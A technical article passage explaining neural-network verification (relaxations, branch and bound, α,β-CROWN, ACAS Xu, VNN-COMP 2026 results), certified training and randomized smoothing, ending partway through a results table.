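A better choice of lines would not help here. The graph of the ReLU against z runs straight from (−2, 0) to (0, 0) and then to (2, 2), and the smallest convex region containing it is the triangle with those corners. The triangle's upper edge is the line (z + 2)/2, so any method that replaces each unit separately with a convex region must allow outputs up to that line. At the input (1, 0), both units receive 1 and output 1, but the triangle includes outputs up to 1.5 for each. These add up to 3, so no such method can prove a bound below 3 from these ranges.

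Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. They spent more than 22 CPU-years computing the best bounds that such relaxations allow for a range of image classifiers. These bounds closed little of the gap between what faster verifiers could prove and what attacks could break, so improving the relaxation of individual units was unlikely to close much more of it.

A verifier can get past the barrier by constraining several units together. Checking each combination of active and inactive units shows that s is at most x1 + 1 on the whole square. Adding this constraint lowers the bound from 3 to 2. Optimisers call such a constraint a cutting plane. In a large network, it is hard to find useful cutting planes without considering every combination of units.

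### Branch and bound

The other way is to split. With the state of both units fixed, the example network is linear in each of four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | s equals | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2·x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

The largest value is 2, so this proves that s is at most 2.5 and also finds its exact maximum.

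Branch and bound first computes a quick bound for the whole problem. If that bound is too loose to prove the property, it splits one unit into its active and inactive cases and bounds each half. If the first unit is inactive, s is the output of the second, which is at most 2, so that half needs no further work. If the first unit is active, the linear bound is still 3, so the second unit has to be split too. The proof therefore needs three final cases instead of four. In a large network, one early bound can remove an enormous number of combinations.

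A tool can also split the inputs. If it cuts the square into four strips by the value of x2 and computes new lines for each strip, the linear bounds are 2.4 for the outer strips and 2.3 for the inner ones, which proves the claim without fixing the state of any unit. This works well with a few inputs. With thousands of pixels, halving one pixel's range hardly changes the bound, so tools for image classifiers usually split units.

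For a ReLU network, branch and bound that splits on whether each unit is active or inactive leads to only finitely many linear cases, so it is complete if it solves those cases exactly.

### α,β-CROWN

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools use linear bound propagation on a graphics processor (GPU) inside branch and bound. The leading example is α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois. The α and β in its name stand for two sets of numbers that it adjusts to tighten its bounds.

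The α values are slopes. An upper bound on a ReLU has one best line, but for a lower bound any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid. In the example network, using the same slope α for both units gives

s ≥ α(x1 + x2) + α(x1 − x2) = 2α·x1

whose smallest value on the square is −2α. A slope of 1 gives a lower bound of −2, while a slope of 0 gives the exact answer, 0. In a deep network the best slope differs from unit to unit, so the tool improves all of them by gradient ascent, much as training improves weights. Every setting along the way gives a correct bound, so it can stop at any point.

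The β values bring in the assumptions made by splitting. In the case where both units are active, s equals 2·x1, and a bound that considers only the square gives −2. But x1 cannot be negative in this case, since x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least zero. Subtracting β times each of them therefore gives another valid lower bound:

s ≥ 2·x1 − β(x1 + x2) − β(x1 − x2) = 2(1 − β)·x1

With β = 1 the bound is exactly 0. The tool can again find a good β by gradient ascent, whereas a traditional solver would solve a linear program for every case. Most of the remaining work is matrix multiplication, so a GPU can process many cases at once.

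The tool also adds cutting planes that constrain several units, and for smaller networks it can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver with tight bounds already computed. The tight bounds avoid the trouble with a large M. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the developers' account of Clip-and-Verify, another addition that cuts away parts of a case that the bounds have already settled. The developers say it can reduce both the problem size and the running time by over 50% on some control problems.

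### ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table that took more than 2 GB of memory, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The neural-network version replaced the table with 45 small networks that together took less than 3 MB.

Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles that give the intruder's position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory (one of five) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (one of nine values) determine which network to use. The network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", and weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

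Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient, since the networks accept a continuous range of inputs and a fault could lie between the tested points. They wrote ten properties and had Reluplex look for violations:

| Situation and required advice | Networks | Proved | Violated | Out of time | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
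| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
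| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 9. Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

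Of the 171 questions, Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and left five open. (It ran in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which, as its developers acknowledged, does not strictly guarantee soundness.)

The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a discrepancy with the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of property 2 did not lead to retraining. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers judged this acceptable.

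Each proof covers only the region its property specifies. Property 3, for instance, concerns an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost exactly ahead and flying almost straight at the aircraft, with both aircraft above a minimum speed. A proof of it does not cover an intruder at 1,400 feet. Property 7 covers every relative position and heading within 60,760 feet, and Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove it.

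Local robustness also took longer to prove over larger regions. For one input point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 in each input could not change the advisory, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. Another point was robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05.

These networks are now a routine benchmark. The 2026 competition applied the first four properties to all 45 networks, which brought the number of problems to 186, and allowed 116 seconds for each. Three tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 186, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

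### The 2026 competition

The VNN-COMP competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets none for a timeout. Each benchmark has the same weight in the total score, and the best tool on it receives 100 points. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances, so a perfect score was 2,400.

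These are the top four of 13 tools, along with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool entered as a baseline:

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |

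In 2025, the top three had been α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT, in that order. Vibecheck, which took second place, was new. Its developers at Stony Brook University call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the program. They built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines published methods with a GPU version of branch and bound that they call "maybe new". It received no penalties for wrong answers.

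Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of what branch and bound adds. SuperSimple runs a gradient attack, then tries bound propagation, and stops if neither gives an answer. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because several benchmarks exclude instances that simple bound propagation can prove. Even so, it suggests that most of the recent effort has gone into finding proofs, which is harder than finding counterexamples.

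The 94% also needs care because nearly a third of all instances come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 units, and the two leading tools solved all of them. In another benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 local-robustness instances, which were selected partly for difficulty and came from six robustly trained image classifiers. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, and tools can use different settings for each benchmark. Vibecheck's close second place is some evidence that the benchmarks do not simply favour one program.

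### What the size of a network tells us

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. These are the results of α,β-CROWN on seven of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
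| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the benchmark for VGG16, by far the largest network here. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. The properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. But Ladner and colleagues do not state how much each value could change, and the result means little without that figure. If the permitted change is small enough, or affects few enough pixels, almost every ReLU stays in the same state throughout the region. The network is then nearly linear there, and a verifier has few ReLUs to split, however many parameters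 the network has.

The vision transformers are tiny by comparison, with two or three layers of three attention heads each, and classify CIFAR-10 photographs with about 60% accuracy. The properties allow each colour value to change by at most 1/255, a single brightness step. The benchmark's designers removed images for which they had found an adversarial example or an easy proof, so the 123 proofs out of 200 do not mean a robust accuracy of 62%. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but Ladner and colleagues caution that this benchmark may not expose wrong verdicts. Still, the proofs cover networks with self-attention, for which limits on the Lipschitz constant have so far guaranteed little.

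The traffic-sign networks are hard to verify because they round many of their internal values to 1 or −1, and no tool proved any property of them. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any properties of the quadrotor controller, which has 275 parameters, and each tool settled all 80.

### Specifications other than local robustness

The quadrotor benchmark concerns stability. A controller is stable if it brings the system back to a target state after a disturbance. A classic way to prove this uses a Lyapunov function V, which assigns each state a number, similar to an energy. If V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and always shrinks by enough at each step, the system must approach the target. In the benchmark, the controller, V and the model of how the quadrotor moves are all neural networks. Connecting them gives one larger network that can compute the change in V. In each instance,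 the verifier has to show that V falls for every state in a ring where V lies between two given values. Any state in the ring where V does not fall is a counterexample, so the specification does not depend on sample inputs.

Checking monotonicity means comparing two inputs. The verifier can run two copies of the network, require one input to be at least as large as the other, and look for a case where the larger input gives the smaller output. This doubles the number of ReLUs. Katz and colleagues used the same construction to check whether any two nearby inputs could produce very different outputs, but managed it only for small networks. In 2026, the competition's second track included 50 monotonicity claims about ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found a counterexample to every one. Training alone evidently did not make these networks monotonic, but a designer can guarantee monotonicity by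 using non-negative weights.

A bound on prediction error is easier to state. Some databases use a network to predict where a record is stored. If the prediction is never off by more than a known amount, the database only has to search a small stretch around it. Each specification gives a range of inputs and the range the output must stay within. The competition's benchmark combines such claims with similar ones about networks that estimate the size of database query results or choose the quality of streamed video, and some monotonicity claims. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 claims in the benchmark.

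Other benchmarks check whether a network's plan for a power grid stays within limits on voltage and power flow, or whether a network's estimate of the remaining life of an aircraft part falls in the expected range. A few use a generative model to define the set of images to check. The power-grid limits involve sines and cosines, which the competition's older specification language could not express, so the benchmark's designers built the calculation of each violation into the network. The verifier then only has to show that one output stays below a threshold, as it does for s. On the power-grid benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties, found counterexamples to six and left one unsettled.

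## What does it cost to train a network whose robustness can be proved?

How hard a network is to verify depends heavily on its weights. Certified training steers the weights towards values for which quickly computed bounds are tight. The resulting networks are far easier to verify but less accurate.

### Robust networks that nobody can certify

Adversarial training, the standard way to make a network hard to attack, runs a short attack on each training image and adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered image correctly. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a seven-layer convolutional network (CNN-7) in this way on CIFAR-10, allowing each colour value to change by up to 2/255. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, the network classified 73.3% of the test images correctly. A branch-and-bound verifier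 with up to ten minutes per image could prove the network robust on only 1.2% of the first 500. For a CNN-7 trained at 8/255, the figures were 41.6% and zero.

Brau and colleagues point out that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may be hard to fool even though there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but it isn't robust if its margins are small.

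Depth is one reason for the difficulty. Suppose a layer rotates a square by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original. If the next layer rotates everything back, interval propagation widens that box by √2 again. The two layers together return their input unchanged, but the computed range is twice as wide as the true one. After ten such layers it is 32 times as wide. Looser bounds force branch and bound to split more units. These rotations are orthogonal matrices, which are ideal for Lipschitz bounds in Euclidean distance, so a network can suit one kind of proof and not another.

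### Training on the bound

The example network shows what certified training changes. Give x2 an adjustable weight w between 0 and 1:

s(x) = ReLU(x1 + w·x2) + ReLU(x1 − w·x2)

With w = 1, this is the original network. Its largest value on the square is 2 for every w in this range, so the claim "s is at most 2.5" is always true. But the interval bound is 2 + 2w, which proves the claim only if w is at most 0.25. Training on the interval bound would therefore reduce w to 0.25, whereas adversarial training would leave w unchanged because an attack never finds a value above 2.

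Limiting w to 0.25 reduces accuracy if the data need a larger w. The network's output at the point (0, 1) equals w, so it would return 0.25 there even if the correct output were 1. A stronger verifier reduces this loss of accuracy by allowing a larger w. The linear relaxation gives a bound of 2 + w, which allows w to be as high as 0.5, and branch and bound proves the claim even at w = 1.

For a classifier, interval propagation computes a guaranteed lower limit mᵢ on the gap between the correct class's score and the score of each wrong class i. This limit holds over the whole perturbation set. The certified loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, puts these pessimistic gaps into the usual cross-entropy formula:

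L_IBP = log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ))

The loss is close to zero only when every guaranteed gap is well above zero, in which case the interval bounds alone certify the image. To keep training stable, programs usually start with a perturbation size of zero and gradually raise it to the target.

### The mixed loss

Training on interval bounds alone sacrifices a lot of accuracy. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, therefore combined the certified loss with the adversarial one. Their simplest method, MTL-IBP, uses a weighted average:

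L = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_IBP

L_adv uses the same cross-entropy formula with the gaps the network produces on the attacked image. Suppose there are two wrong classes, the gaps under attack are 1 and 2.5, and the guaranteed gaps are −1 and 0.5. Then L_adv is 0.37 and L_IBP is 1.46. The true worst-case loss lies between them, since the attack may have missed the worst input and the intervals include outputs that no input produces. With α = 0.5, the mixed loss is 0.92.

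The adversarial term trains the network to classify real perturbed images correctly, and the certified term narrows the intervals so that a verifier can later prove that it does. Raising α from near 0 to near 1 makes the network easier to verify but less accurate. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found the best compromise at an α of about 0.5 for perturbations of 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective, and between 0.001 and 0.01 for perturbations of 2/255. Such a small α can still matter, because a guaranteed gap of −200 gives a certified loss of about 200, and even 1% of that is larger than the adversarial loss in the example.

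The mixed loss in MTL-IBP can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. Like adversarial training, MTL-IBP favors robust networks but does not guarantee that training will produce one.

### The paradox of certified training

Researchers who trained networks on linear relaxations got worse results than those who used plain intervals, even though linear relaxations give tighter bounds. This is surprising because looser bounds force the network to change more than it needs to. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović and colleagues attribute the worse results to how the bounds respond to changes in the weights.

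CROWN, for example, chooses the lower line for each ReLU according to the range of its input. If the range is −1 to 0.99, it uses the flat line at 0. If the range is −1 to 1.01, it uses the line with slope 1, whose lowest value is −1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the bound jump by 1. Gradient descent works poorly with such jumps because it relies on small steps having small effects. Another relaxation, DeepZ, has no jumps, but its bounds are highly sensitive to the weights from early in training. Interval bounds are looser but easier to optimise.

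De Palma and colleagues tested whether a training loss should match the true worst-case loss as closely as possible, and found that closeness was a poor guide to which loss would train the best network. They estimated the worst-case loss by running branch and bound on 100 validation images. The best networks came from losses that overestimated it at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255.

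Loose intervals are also a property of a particular network, and a different network may compute the same function with tight ones. On the square, 2 − ReLU(2 − s) always equals s, because s never exceeds 2. Interval propagation puts s between 0 and 4, so 2 − s lies between −2 and 2, its ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and the final output lies between 0 and 2, which is the exact range. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved more generally in 2020 that, for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as desired and has nearly exact interval bounds. But their theorem does not show how to find such a network by training, and the network may be very large. De Palma notes that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more than those trained with intervals, and that researchers are working on the optimisation problem, for instance by smoothing the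 loss.

### Six networks and their timeouts

Ladner and colleagues report results for the six networks, trained with MTL-IBP, that supplied the 60 difficult instances in the 2026 competition. They include wider versions of CNN-7 and networks for TinyImageNet, a collection of small images in 200 categories. α,β-CROWN tried to verify all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column is the remainder, the images that the network classifies correctly but for which the verifier finished its search and so must have found a counterexample.

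| Images and perturbation | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Timed out | Correct but not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 21.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 11.0% |
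| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.5% |

Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, that is about 35 days of computing without an answer. The timeouts also leave it unclear which of the two networks at 2/255 is more robust. The true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6% for CNN-7 and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide version, so the wide network could be more robust even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

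The network misclassifies 43% of the unaltered images and has been shown to fail on another 20% when they are perturbed by up to 8/255. At that radius the verifier leaves only 1.3% of images undecided, so a faster one could raise certified accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

### The gap between attacks and proofs

Adversarially trained networks score much higher at 8/255, but nobody has proved these scores. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces an older copy, in which the leading CIFAR-10 network has 93.27% accuracy on unaltered images and 71.07% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a newer network by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place, so the record must now be higher. It is therefore at least 35 points above the 35.49% that α,β-CROWN certified for CNN-7.

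Much of this gap has to do with size and data. The network with 71.07% is far larger than CNN-7, and its developers added 50 million generated images to the training data. De Palma's experiments allow a fairer comparison, because he trained the same CNN-7 design both ways at 8/255. The adversarially trained version had 78.2% ordinary accuracy and 41.6% under AutoAttack, while the certified version had 55.1% and 36.8%. For a network of this size, provability cost about 23 points of ordinary accuracy but only 5 points of accuracy under attack. (Adversarial training has a price of its own. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture and finds that they lose a substantial amount of accuracy on unaltered images.)

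Certified training might not gain as much from larger networks. In the table, widening CNN-7 at 2/255 raised ordinary accuracy by nearly two points but more than doubled the timeouts. On TinyImageNet, certified accuracy rose by half a point.

A better attack may also lower the 71% figure. The leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, and for the top two networks in Carlini's copy it matches the AutoAttack figure, so no known attack had beaten AutoAttack on them. This is decent evidence that most of their robustness is real, but many defences had the same kind of evidence before adaptive attacks broke them. Adversarial training has a better record than most.

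### Attempts to narrow the gap

Several recent methods try to transfer the strengths of an adversarially trained network to one that a verifier can handle. De Palma does this by distillation, in which a "student" network learns partly from the outputs or internal values of a "teacher". He adds a term to a mixed loss to keep the values in the student's last hidden layer close to the teacher's. At a perturbation of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, this raised ordinary accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, averaged over six runs. At 8/255, ordinary accuracy rose by one percentage point and certified accuracy hardly changed. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, certified accuracy was 14.1% at 1/255.

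*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses the teacher more simply. Its method, AD-CERT, trains the student to give a perturbed image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original. This objective replaces the adversarial term in the mixed loss and leaves the interval term unchanged. The paper reports certified accuracies of 65.1% at 2/255 and 35.8% at 8/255, the best in its comparison for ReLU networks.

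The competition's CNN-7, trained with the MTL-IBP loss and without a teacher, did better than AD-CERT at 2/255. Its certified accuracy is 66.0% and its ordinary accuracy is 83.5%, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 79.2% for AD-CERT. The same loss gave a certified accuracy of only 63.2% in De Palma and colleagues' original experiments, so careful tuning seems to matter at least as much as the new terms in the loss.

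At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely improved. In Melis and colleagues' comparison, plain interval training reaches 35.3% certified accuracy, and later methods mostly raise ordinary accuracy, from 48.5% to about 54%. The best certified accuracy in the comparison is 40.4%, from SortNet, a network whose architecture limits its Lipschitz constant to 1, with distance measured as the largest change to any single number. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at perturbations of this size, and suggests trying distillation on Lipschitz networks instead.

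## How can random sampling yield a robustness certificate?

Randomized smoothing can certify robustness without changing the network, whereas certified training and Lipschitz layers modify the network to make its robustness provable. The smoothed classifier takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of an input. This vote is provably stable under small changes to the input, even when the network's own predictions are unstable.

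### The smoothed classifier

The existing network is called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ alters every number in the input. Let pA be the winning class's share of this vote, over infinitely many noisy copies, and pB the runner-up's share. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within a Euclidean distance of

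R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.84 into about 1 and 0.99 into 2.33. With only two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(pA).

Suppose the example network has an alarm that sounds when s exceeds 1.5. With σ = 0.25, about 83.7% of noisy copies of the input (0.5, 0.3) cause no alarm. The smoothed system therefore raises no alarm at that input, and its certified radius is 0.25 × 0.98 = 0.245, slightly less than the 0.25 distance to the original alarm's boundary.

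### Why the radius holds

Moving the input shifts the distribution of its noisy copies, and the wider the noise, the less a given shift changes that distribution. For any class and any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of the vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ as a function of the input. A change δ to the input can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most the same amount. The winner stays ahead as long as 2‖δ‖/σ is less than Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB), which gives R. This is the margin argument for Lipschitz networks, except that the Lipschitz bound comes from averaging over noise, so the base classifier doesn't need one.

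The constant 1/σ comes from a worst-case argument. Suppose the base classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies of x. An adversary may arrange those errors anywhere, and wants them to make up as large a share as possible of the noisy copies of x + δ. The best places are those where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original one. For Gaussian noise, that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. The adversary should therefore put all the errors beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (Statisticians know this reasoning as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.) With such a boundary, the winner's share falls from pA to

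Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

and reaches one half when ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to the nearest error is the same expression. It was only an estimate for an ordinary network because it assumed a flat boundary, but it is a guarantee for the smoothed classifier because a flat boundary is the worst case.

Earlier proofs gave smaller radii. Cohen and colleagues' radius is the largest that can be proved from the two vote shares alone, because for any larger change to the input, some base classifier with the same shares would give a different smoothed answer. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness, still describes this form of bound as the best performing.

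### From samples to a certificate

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly, so the certification program estimates them:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the commonest class as a guess.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it returns that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on pA that is correct with 99.9% confidence.
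4. If the bound is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound).

The last step assumes the worst case, in which one rival class gets every remaining vote. Step 2 uses fresh copies because a class may win the first round partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would overestimate its share.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ, slightly less than the 2.33σ that a known share of 0.99 would give. The loss is greater when the vote is unanimous. Unanimity is a clean test run, so the bound on a proportion is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error. With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000,

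0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.999931, and Φ⁻¹(0.999931) = 3.81

The certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ for any input, even if the base classifier gives the same answer everywhere. Raising this cap to 4σ takes about 220,000 samples, 5σ takes 24 million and 6σ takes seven billion.

The cap affects the example network at (−0.5, 0), where the nearest alarm is 1.25 away. The Lipschitz constant certified a radius of only 0.75 there. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 would certify almost the full 1.25 if the vote shares were known exactly, because it accounts for the flat region around the point. With 100,000 samples, it certifies at most 0.95.

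Prediction without a certificate needs fewer samples, because the program only has to establish which class is ahead. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that 100 samples took 0.15 seconds and led the program to abstain on 12% of images. With 10,000 samples, it abstained on 1%. The certificate rules out a change of class, but an attacker can still cause more abstentions by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied.

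### What the certificate covers

A smoothing certificate states that no input within distance R of the original changes the smoothed classifier's answer. That claim is either true or false, but the evidence for it is statistical, so the program can issue a false certificate. For any input fixed before the program draws its noise, the probability of this is at most 0.1%.

The same samples can also give an estimated failure rate, but this is a different claim from a certificate. If 99% of noisy copies get the same label, a tester can conclude that the base classifier changes its answer on roughly 1% of random perturbations, but not whether an attacker could find one of them nearby. The smoothing theorem uses the same 99% to show that no perturbation up to 2.29σ changes the majority vote over noisy copies, though it doesn't guarantee that the base classifier's own answer stays the same.

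The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier. Suppose extra units gave the example network a spike that sets off the alarm at every point within 0.011 of (−0.5, 0). With σ = 0.25, about 0.1% of the noisy copies of (−0.5, 0) land on the spike. The smoothed system therefore stays silent there, with a certified radius of about 0.77, although the original network sounds the alarm at that point. Smoothing has repaired the network if the spike was a defect, but if the spike marked a small, real hazard, the smoothed system misses it and is still certified as robust there.

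The 0.1% chance of error applies to each input separately. Over 1,000 test images, there could be one false certificate on average, and the chance of at least one could be as high as 63%. Hu and colleagues argue that even this error rate makes smoothing unsuitable where certificates must be absolute, and that reducing it takes many more samples. The second claim seems overstated. Lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the cap on the certified radius at 100,000 samples only from 3.81σ to 3.53σ, and tripling the samples restores it. At a one-in-a-billion chance of error, mistakes in the software are a greater risk than sampling error.

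### Denoising before classifying

The base classifier has to recognise very noisy images, which ordinary training does not prepare it to do. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10 with and without noise in training. Without noise, three of these methods certified between 10% and 13% of images at the smallest radius, about the level of guessing among ten classes. Training with noise raised this to between 56% and 70%.

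Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifier on noisy images. With a ResNet-50, they certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. No other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet images at the time.

The alternative is to remove the noise from the images before classifying them. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put a specially trained denoiser in front of a fixed, pretrained classifier. The theorem still applies because it holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser and classifier combined. This early method certified only 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

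Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from images. Its input is an image scaled by √a plus noise of variance 1 − a, where a depends on the step of the diffusion process. They chose the step at which (1 − a)/a equals σ², scaled the noisy image by √a, ran the model once and passed the result to a standard classifier. For ImageNet, they used both models without further training. Certified accuracy rose to 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, 14 points above the previous best result, and to 54.3% at a radius of 1.

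Training a diffusion model to remove every level of noise seems to make it better at removing each one. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, a standard classifier was right 60.1% of the time when the images were first cleaned by a denoiser trained only on that level, and 72.3% of the time when the denoiser was trained on the full range. Diffusion models normally generate an image in many random steps, but a single step worked better for cleaning images before classification. Repeated steps produced sharper images with invented details, and sometimes the result showed a different object.

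Part of the improvement came from better classifiers and more data. The ImageNet classifier had 305 million parameters and an ordinary accuracy of 88.6%. The researchers acknowledge that their off-the-shelf classifiers were trained on larger datasets than the ones they were tested on. But a smaller classifier, trained only on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned on denoised images, did about as well on that dataset as the larger off-the-shelf one.

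More recent work has also tried to reduce the amount of sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* computes the effect of the noise analytically, using a locally linear approximation of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and certification nearly ten times as fast. Because the method uses an approximation, its certificates require proof that it does not overstate how often the network predicts the winning class under noise.

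### Noise against accuracy

More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the image. Carlini and colleagues report these ImageNet results for three noise levels. They used 10,000 samples per image, which lowers the cap on the radius to 3.2σ.

| σ | Cap on the radius | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
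| 0.5 | 1.60 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
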